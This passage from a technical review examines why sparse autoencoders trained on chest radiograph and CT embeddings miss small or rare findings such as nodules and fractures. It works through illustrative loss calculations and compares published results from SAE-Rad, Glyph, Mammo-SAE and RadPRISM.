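Rare findings also need a large test set. If fractures were as common as in MIMIC-CXR's labels, SAE-Rad's 3,403 test images would include about 58 of them. An AUROC near 0.8 would have a standard error of about 0.035, so a modest difference between the probe and the features could easily be noise.

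Some published work covers parts of this test. Besides the ten-feature result for CT and MRI mentioned earlier (87.8% of downstream performance), *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* reports that matching images by their five strongest features preserves 97.7% of the retrieval quality of the full embeddings. These are overall figures, and an average can hide failure on one finding. For example, nine tasks at 95% and one at 23%, weighted equally, would also average 87.8%. The study of frozen CT encoders described earlier gave separate results for effusion and nodules, but for raw coordinates rather than SAE features.

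*Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) compares linear probes with fine-tuned models on radiographs, and gives separate results for small pneumothoraces with and without a chest tube. The SAE comparison should use the same split. Otherwise, a feature that responds to chest tubes could score highly for pneumothorax, and the test would wrongly show that the SAE had isolated the disease.

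Running the comparison would be cheap. RAD-DINO's weights are public, the labels already exist, and an SAE like SAE-Rad's costs very little to train.

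## Why small and rare findings are missed, and what has been tried

Information about a lung nodule can be lost at several points between the radiograph and the list of features. A feature for the nodule may improve the SAE's training objective too little to be learned. The embedding of the whole image may contain little information about the nodule, or the image encoder may represent other structures better. The nodule may also share a feature with findings it often accompanies. Researchers have tried remedies for all four problems, but mostly on text or other kinds of medical images, so it is still uncertain how much each problem matters for chest radiographs.

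### What an SAE gains from a weak, rare finding

SAE training favours features that lower the average loss the most. Suppose a finding adds strength $a$ along one direction, at right angles to everything else, in a share $p$ of the images. Without a feature for it, the SAE leaves a squared error of $a^2$ on each of those images. With a feature and an L1 penalty of $\lambda$, the best activation is $\max(0,\,a-\lambda/2)$, as in the earlier example of a pacemaker at strength 2. The remaining error is then $\lambda^2/4$ and the penalty is $\lambda(a-\lambda/2)$. If $a$ is above $\lambda/2$, the feature therefore lowers the average loss by

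$$p\left[a^2-\frac{\lambda^2}{4}-\lambda\left(a-\frac{\lambda}{2}\right)\right]=p\left(a-\frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

If $a$ is lower than that, the gain is zero. The numbers below are illustrative, with $\lambda=0.2$.

| Finding | Share of images, $p$ | Strength, $a$ | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | 30% | 1 | 0.243 |
| Nodule | 2% | 0.3 | 0.0008 |
| Piercing | 0.1% | 1 | 0.0008 |
| Nodule in one of ten locations | 0.2% | 0.3 | 0.00008 |

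The device's gain is about 300 times the nodule's, because the device is 15 times as common and its greater strength contributes another factor of 20.

The piercing has the same gain as the nodule even though it is a twentieth as common. SAE-Rad did learn a feature for piercings, perhaps because piercings look much like one another, whereas nodules differ in position, size and sharpness. If nodules in ten parts of the lung shift the embedding in ten unrelated directions, each direction has only a tenth of the gain.

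Other kinds of SAE reduce the disadvantage but do not remove it. A gated SAE restores activations above the same threshold of $\lambda/2$ to full strength, so the reconstruction improves by $pa^2$. This improvement is 0.3 for the device and 0.0018 for the nodule, a ratio of 167. A TopK SAE has no penalty, so its gain is also $pa^2$, but only on images where the feature is among the $k$ strongest. In a patient with a pacemaker, a large effusion and an enlarged heart, a faint nodule may not be among them.

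A gain of 0.0008 is still positive, so a large enough dictionary with unlimited training data should eventually include the nodule. In practice, a nodule feature competes for a place in the dictionary with extra features for common findings. Suppose the dictionary already has separate features for left and right effusions, at right angles to each other, and 5% of patients have both effusions at strength 1. Encoding such a patient with the two features gives a loss of 0.38, while a single "effusion on both sides" feature gives 0.27. Adding that third feature lowers the average loss by about 0.005, nearly seven times the nodule's gain, even though the first two features can already express everything it does.

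Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version of this. When a concept spans several dimensions, an extra direction can lower the L1-penalised loss even if the existing directions can already rebuild the concept exactly. The proof assumes the best possible activations for every input and doesn't cover TopK. To address the problem, they give each concept a small group of directions that switch on together. On the language model GPT-2, this reduced absorption, in which narrow features take over cases that belong to a general one, but made reconstructions less accurate. Such groups might suit nodules or rib fractures that vary by position, though Dalili and Mahdavi tested only language models.

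### How many images each feature gets

SAE-Rad's features are each active on an average of only about 66 training images (239,931 images times 13.6 active features per image, divided by 49,152 entries). This average covers all features, whatever they represent, and a given finding may appear in many more images. At the 1.7% rate in MIMIC-CXR's labels, about 4,100 of the training images would show a fracture. If all of these were rib fractures, spread evenly over 24 ribs and over fresh and healed breaks, each combination of rib and fracture age would have about 85 images.

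Whether 66 or 85 images are enough depends on the strength of the signal. Suppose someone knew which images showed a finding and averaged their embeddings to estimate its direction. If unrelated differences between patients have a typical size of 1, averaging 66 images reduces them to $1/\sqrt{66}\approx 0.12$. The cosine between the estimated and true directions is then 0.99 for a finding of strength 1, 0.93 for strength 0.3, and only 0.63 for strength 0.1. An SAE has a harder task because it isn't told which images show the finding.

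Training on more images would plausibly recover more subtle findings, but this is inferred from the arithmetic, and the five experiments did not test it. One could test it by training the same SAE on, say, 30,000, 100,000 and 240,000 radiographs, repeating each run from several random starting points, and counting the findings that reappear. The dictionary would have to stay the same size, since SAE-Rad's test showed that a larger dictionary can explain more variance without producing better reports.

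### Evidence from CT and MRI

A comparison between images and reports suggests that the number of examples isn't the only limit. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained one SAE on 15,331 abdominal CT examinations and another on the radiology reports for the same examinations. Both SAEs were nested, with 8,192 entries and 40 active at a time. The report SAE produced 3,315 features, and the image SAE produced only 343.

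If no other entries ever activate, the average report feature is active on about 1.2% of examinations ($40/3{,}315$), and the average image feature on about 12%. A feature active on 12% of examinations can't represent a finding present in 2% of patients, although some of the 343 image features must be narrower than average. The number of examinations was the same for both, so it can't explain the tenfold difference.

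The encoders are a more likely explanation. The text model produces 4,096 numbers per report, while the image model, Merlin, condenses a whole CT volume into 2,048. A small finding also has its own words in a report, whereas a 1 cm nodule occupies about 80 of the eight million voxels in a volume. Holland and colleagues note that the report features were finer-grained, even though a report is a condensed description of the images. They call for image encoders better suited to finding fine details.

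They also found that nested SAEs generalised better than an ordinary TopK SAE, most clearly at a second hospital, but a larger nested dictionary brought no meaningful benefit. Reconstruction improved as the number of active features rose to about 40, with little gain beyond that.

With these settings, the image features and the full embedding predicted future diagnoses about equally well, both averaging an AUROC of 0.73 on held-out patients. But the researchers chose the 141 diagnoses partly because the embeddings predicted them well. Many of the image features they discuss represent large or bright findings, such as fluid in the abdomen, an enlarged spleen and calcified arteries, so an SAE could miss every small nodule and still do well on this test.

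Nesting can both hurt and help the recovery of a rare finding. A feature in the first of four groups contributes to all four reconstructions, while a feature in the last group contributes to only one. The loss therefore gives a feature for a common device in the first group four times the weight of an equally useful feature in the last, on top of the differences in the table of gains. But nesting also encourages the SAE to learn one general nodule feature before several narrow ones, and that general feature would have every nodule to learn from rather than a tenth of them.

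*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* shows this ordering on 909,873 CT and MRI slices. For the medical encoder BiomedParse, the median feature was active on about 40,000 slices in the first group and 1,200 in the last. For DINOv3, an encoder trained on general images, the medians were 17,000 and 152. Most of the features that matched consistent anatomy were in the last group, so the rarely active features in this study were not just noise.

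However, the slices come from only 1,844 scans, or nearly 500 per scan, so all 152 slices that activate a narrow feature could come from one patient. For a rare disease, the number of patients who have it matters more than the number of slices.

The study also trained an SAE on the embeddings of an encoder with random weights, a control that the radiograph experiments lack. This SAE explained up to 91.5% of the variance, but its features scored an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.65 on recognising anatomy, compared with 0.907 for the full embeddings of the trained BiomedParse. The variance explained by SAE-Rad (84.3%) and MedSAE (98%) therefore doesn't show that their features are meaningful.

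Ten features recovered 87.8% of BiomedParse's performance, an AUROC of about 0.80. On the same scale, guessing (an AUROC of 0.5) would score 55%, and the best result from the random-weights control would score 72%. Measured as improvement over guessing, the ten features kept about 73% of what the full embedding achieved. For DINOv3, ten features recovered 82.4% of the full embedding's AUROC, or about 61% of its improvement over guessing.

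Using every feature of the best BiomedParse SAE, instead of only ten, raised the figure only from 87.8% to 90.2%. Most of the loss therefore came from replacing the embedding with SAE features, not from limiting their number. These results are not direct evidence about small lesions, because the tasks were anatomical and the dataset excludes cases with disease.

### Combining several SAEs

SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learn partly different features, so combining several could recover findings that a single one misses. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) tried two ways of combining them on language models in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*.

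Naive bagging trains several SAEs independently and averages their reconstructions, which is equivalent to joining their dictionaries into one and scaling down the activations. Boosting trains the SAEs one after another, each on the error left by those before it.

Boosting addresses the problem of small gains more directly by training a second SAE on the first one's error. In the toy example, the first SAE encodes the device at 0.9 and leaves an error of 0.1. With the same penalty, the second SAE gains nothing by encoding that error, because it is no larger than $\lambda/2$. If the first SAE missed the nodule, the nodule remains at its full strength of 0.3, so the second SAE gains more by encoding it than by encoding the rest of the device. In SAE-Rad, which was trained on real radiographs, the error makes up 15.7% of the variance, and much of that could be noise or small errors in encoding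 common findings.

Gadgil and colleagues report that ensembles reconstructed the embeddings better than a single SAE with the same total number of features, and that repeated runs agreed more closely. The ensembles were also better at detecting concepts and removing spurious correlations. But each SAE trained on 800 million tokens of text, over 3,000 times as many as the class tokens available to SAE-Rad. With fewer examples, a second SAE might fit patient-specific quirks rather than nodules in what the first SAE failed to reconstruct.

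CXR-LanIC used an ensemble but did not test whether it helps with rare findings on chest radiographs. A useful experiment would be to apply boosting to an SAE trained on RAD-DINO's class tokens, then measure how well the new features detect each label in held-out patients.

### Small lesions in a whole-image embedding

A nodule could almost vanish from an embedding that summarises the whole image, as a simple average shows. Suppose a nodule appears in four of RAD-DINO's 1,369 patches and an effusion appears in 300, each with a strength of 1 in those patches and 0 elsewhere. Averaged over all patches, the effusion has a strength of 0.22 and the nodule 0.003. The class token isn't a plain average, because attention can weight some patches more than others, but a small lesion may still contribute little to it.

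Training on individual patches restores the nodule's full strength but makes it rarer in the training data. If 2% of images have a nodule that covers four patches, about 0.006% of patches show one. If 30% of images have a device that crosses 60 patches, 1.3% of patches show one. With both at strength 1 and $\lambda=0.2$, the device's gain is 225 times the nodule's, compared with 300 times in the whole-image example. A patch-level SAE therefore still learns more readily from findings that cover a large area than from small ones.

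What improves is the number of examples. At these rates, SAE-Rad's images would provide about 19,000 nodule patches, all with a strong signal.

The best evidence that patch-level features can track small findings comes from mammography. In *Mammo-SAE*, Nakka (2025) trained an SAE on the embeddings of patches (small image regions) from about 20,000 mammograms of 5,000 patients. The encoder was Mammo-CLIP, further trained to detect suspicious calcifications, small white specks of calcium. Of the ten features most active on images with calcifications, seven were strongly active inside the area radiologists had marked, although neither the encoder nor the SAE had been given those marks.

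Keeping only about ten features per class and setting the rest to zero nearly preserved the classifier's accuracy in several cases. Removing more than ten made accuracy fall sharply. These results are causal evidence that the features affect the prediction.

Nakka ranked features by their average activation over all positions in images with the finding, without subtracting their activation in other images. This favours features that cover large areas, even if they are unrelated to calcifications. One of the top features was active on the background in both groups of images. Ranking by the strongest activation in each image, as the drain experiment did, would suit small findings better.

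The location measurements are also hard to interpret. The text describes the mass features as poorly aligned with the marked regions and the calcification features as better aligned, but in the table of scores, the ten mass features average 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the ten calcification features average 0.11.

The metric may explain why small findings are missed. It draws boxes around the most active 5% of positions, and a box counts as a match only if its overlap with the marked area is at least 25% of their combined area. If a calcification covers 1% of the image and the active positions form a single block around it, the overlap is at most 20%, so the feature would fail even if it were centred exactly on the calcification.

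Nakka did not train an SAE on whole-image embeddings for comparison, so the study doesn't show that patches explain the success. Calcifications also stand out sharply, more like a surgical clip than a faint lung nodule. To test whether patches help on radiographs, one could train one SAE on RAD-DINO's class tokens and another on its patch embeddings, then compare their best features for nodules of different sizes.

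### Structures the encoder favours

Some findings may be missed because of RAD-DINO, the encoder used in three of the five experiments. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* compares it with MedImageInsight, an encoder that learns by matching images with reports. The researchers continued training both encoders for the same amount of time on up to 3.5 million chest radiographs from the Mayo Clinic. They then froze the encoders and trained classifiers that could use image regions from four layers.

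The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve, where random guessing would score about the same as a finding's frequency. "Released" is the public version, and "extended" is the version trained on all 3.5 million images.

| Finding | Frequency | RAD-DINO, released | RAD-DINO, extended | MedImageInsight, released | MedImageInsight, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon pump in the aorta | 0.56% | 82.3 | 85.6 | 81.5 | 83.6 |
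| Thickened airway walls | 0.60% | 9.6 | 9.7 | 10.3 | 12.6 |
| Hernia | 0.81% | 65.7 | 68.3 | 65.1 | 68.6 |
| Interstitial lung disease | 1.97% | 21.1 | 22.0 | 21.2 | 23.6 |
| Rib fracture | 2.28% | 42.8 | 46.1 | 45.1 | 51.8 |
| Pneumothorax | 2.61% | 74.9 | 77.8 | 76.8 | 81.6 |
| Tracheostomy tube | 3.23% | 94.4 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 95.5 |

RAD-DINO scores 82.3 on balloon pumps and 9.6 on thickened airway walls. The two findings are about equally rare, so rarity can't explain the difference. Balloon pumps are much easier to see, and radiologists probably agree on them more often. The researchers suspect that noisy labels explain several of the low scores, because radiologists disagree, reports contain mistakes, and the language model that extracted the labels made errors. They did not include lung nodules or masses among the findings.

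The rib-fracture score is higher than expected from the linear probes on RAD-DINO described earlier, which reached only 13.4. The new classifier could focus on the relevant region and had about 34,000 positive training examples. The datasets and labels differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the result suggests that RAD-DINO's patch embeddings contain substantial information about rib fractures. If so, the lack of a rib-fracture feature among SAE-Rad's published examples may be due more to the class token, the SAE or the choice of examples than to what RAD-DINO can detect.

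Training the encoders on more images improved results for rib fractures more than for any other finding, and helped MedImageInsight more than RAD-DINO. MedImageInsight improved significantly over its released version with 30,000 images from the Mayo Clinic, while RAD-DINO needed 100,000. An SAE on an encoder with this extra training might recover more findings, even with the same SAE training set.

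RAD-DINO's advantage is in tracing lines and tubes. The researchers trained simple models to outline these devices on a public collection of 17,000 radiographs and measured the Hausdorff distance, which is large if any part of the outline is far off. For feeding tubes, the distance was 24.8 with the extended RAD-DINO and 58.9 with the extended MedImageInsight. For central lines, it was 26.9 and 48.3.

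The researchers hypothesize that RAD-DINO's training encourages "curve-continuity features", which follow long, thin structures. During training, one copy of the network must predict what another copy computes for hidden patches. If a tube enters a hidden patch on one side and leaves on the other, its course is easy to predict. Reports help much less because they rarely describe that course.

By the same reasoning, this kind of training should do little to help a model learn to represent nodules. If a hidden patch contains the whole nodule, nothing around it shows that it is there. A hidden break in a rib is no easier to predict, because the visible parts on either side suggest an intact rib. This reasoning would help explain why SAEs on RAD-DINO recover so many devices, but it extends a hypothesis that the researchers did not test directly.

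Labels can partly make up for the difference. Adding labels for tubes to MedImageInsight's training improved its score for feeding tubes from 58.9 to 49.8 and its score for central lines from 48.3 to 40.0. Labels for nodules or fractures might similarly help with those findings. The tube labels also improved the detection of an enlarged heart and pleural thickening on a small public dataset, but not on the much larger Mayo Clinic set. The researchers suspect that the model uses tubes as a shortcut, since they often indicate severe illness.

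### Findings that occur together

More images and a better encoder wouldn't separate findings that almost always appear together, as the toy case of "pacemaker with effusion" showed. Holland and colleagues had this problem with blood and urine tests. None of their features isolated the loss of protein in urine, an important sign of kidney disease. The abnormal values were spread over several features dominated by low albumin, a blood protein that falls when the kidneys leak it. They also had to describe some features as combinations of findings, and could not tell whether the encoder, the SAE or the patients' illnesses had joined the findings.

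An SAE can keep overlapping findings separate. The same study has one image feature for fluid in the abdomen and another for that fluid together with pleural effusion and general swelling, even though the two features are correlated (0.61).

Describing features using reports also loses some findings that the SAE recovered. A language model named the features from the reports, then had to pick out the 20 examinations in which each feature was active from a new set of 40. Among features associated with future disease, it reached 75% accuracy for 88.6% of features from reports but only 52.5% of features from images. One image feature that failed this test was associated with later sepsis. Radiologists who looked at the scans found badly swollen, fluid-filled loops of bowel, which the reports had not consistently described.

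*RadPRISM* (Drexel, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by choosing the concepts first. Two radiologists defined 19 concepts, including fractures, masses and several kinds of device. A language model then split the reports from 203,602 chest X-ray examinations in Munich into passages about each concept. During training, each concept has its own part of the image representation, which learns to match only the passages about that concept. A sentence about a small fracture therefore no longer competes with the rest of the report.

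This raised the average AUROC from 0.717, for a model trained on whole reports with the same encoders and data, to 0.868. Neither figure involved training a classifier on labels. RadPRISM did better on all 19 concepts, but the differences between them remained large:

| Best concepts | AUROC | Weakest concepts | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker | 0.992 | Fibrosis | 0.794 |
| Central venous line | 0.967 | Emphysema | 0.790 |
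| Chest drain | 0.955 | Mediastinum | 0.772 |
| Airway device | 0.953 | Mass | 0.767 |
| Pulmonary oedema | 0.936 | Fracture | 0.759 |

This is close to the pattern in the SAE experiments, where devices and oedema ranked highest and masses and fractures lowest. Here, every concept had its own space and its own text, so merging can't fully explain the weak results on small findings. The reports may be part of the cause. Fibrosis and emphysema had the fewest usable passages, and radiologists who corrected the extracted text agreed less on masses and fractures than on many other concepts.

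The results on radiographs from Stanford were similar. The AUROC was 0.926 for effusion and 0.902 for devices, but 0.810 for lung lesions and 0.767 for fractures. Training a linear classifier on the same representation with labels raised the fracture AUROC by 0.092, so the representation contained some information about fractures that was not aligned with the text.

Pneumothorax had the highest score at Stanford, 0.973, but the location was usually wrong. Drexel and colleagues checked whether the point with the most attention fell inside the area that radiologists had marked. It did for 98% of enlarged hearts and 64% of lung lesions, but for only 10% of pneumothoraces. The confidence interval for pneumothorax runs from 0 to 30%, so the test probably included only about ten cases. A thin strip of air is also easy for a single point to miss.

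A classifier that relies on chest drains could also produce this result. Even when drains have their own part of the representation, the pneumothorax part can use them too. If most patients whose reports mention a pneumothorax have a drain, detecting the drain still helps to match the image with the text.

### What a fixed list of concepts leaves out

Within each concept, RadPRISM preserves more detail than a label. For a new image, it can retrieve the most similar passages about that concept from earlier reports, with details such as the type of device, the side, or the radiologist's degree of certainty. In a study with 200 radiographs, radiologists judged 78% of these retrievals correct, counting the top three passages. The figure was 71% for masses and 66% for fractures.

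A finding outside the 19 concepts has no space of its own. No one specified in advance SAE-Rad's features for piercings and inverted images, or the drain experiment's features for printed text and image borders. A radiologist who designs a list of clinical concepts has little reason to include a hospital's text marker, although a classifier may use it as a shortcut. RadPRISM also misses findings that radiologists rarely write down, because all of its supervision comes from reports. This approach could miss a finding like the swollen bowel in the CT study.

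The two methods also serve different purposes. RadPRISM builds a new representation that includes fractures, which is useful for detecting them. It doesn't show whether an existing model such as MAIRA-2 represents fractures, or which other cues that model uses.

One could combine them by training an SAE on RadPRISM's representation of masses, using only images that show one. If 2% of radiographs show a mass or nodule, a type of nodule present in 0.2% of all radiographs would make up 10% of that set. The gain from representing it would be 50 times as large, and it would no longer compete with pacemakers for a place in the dictionary. But the SAE would still have to learn its direction from the same few patients.
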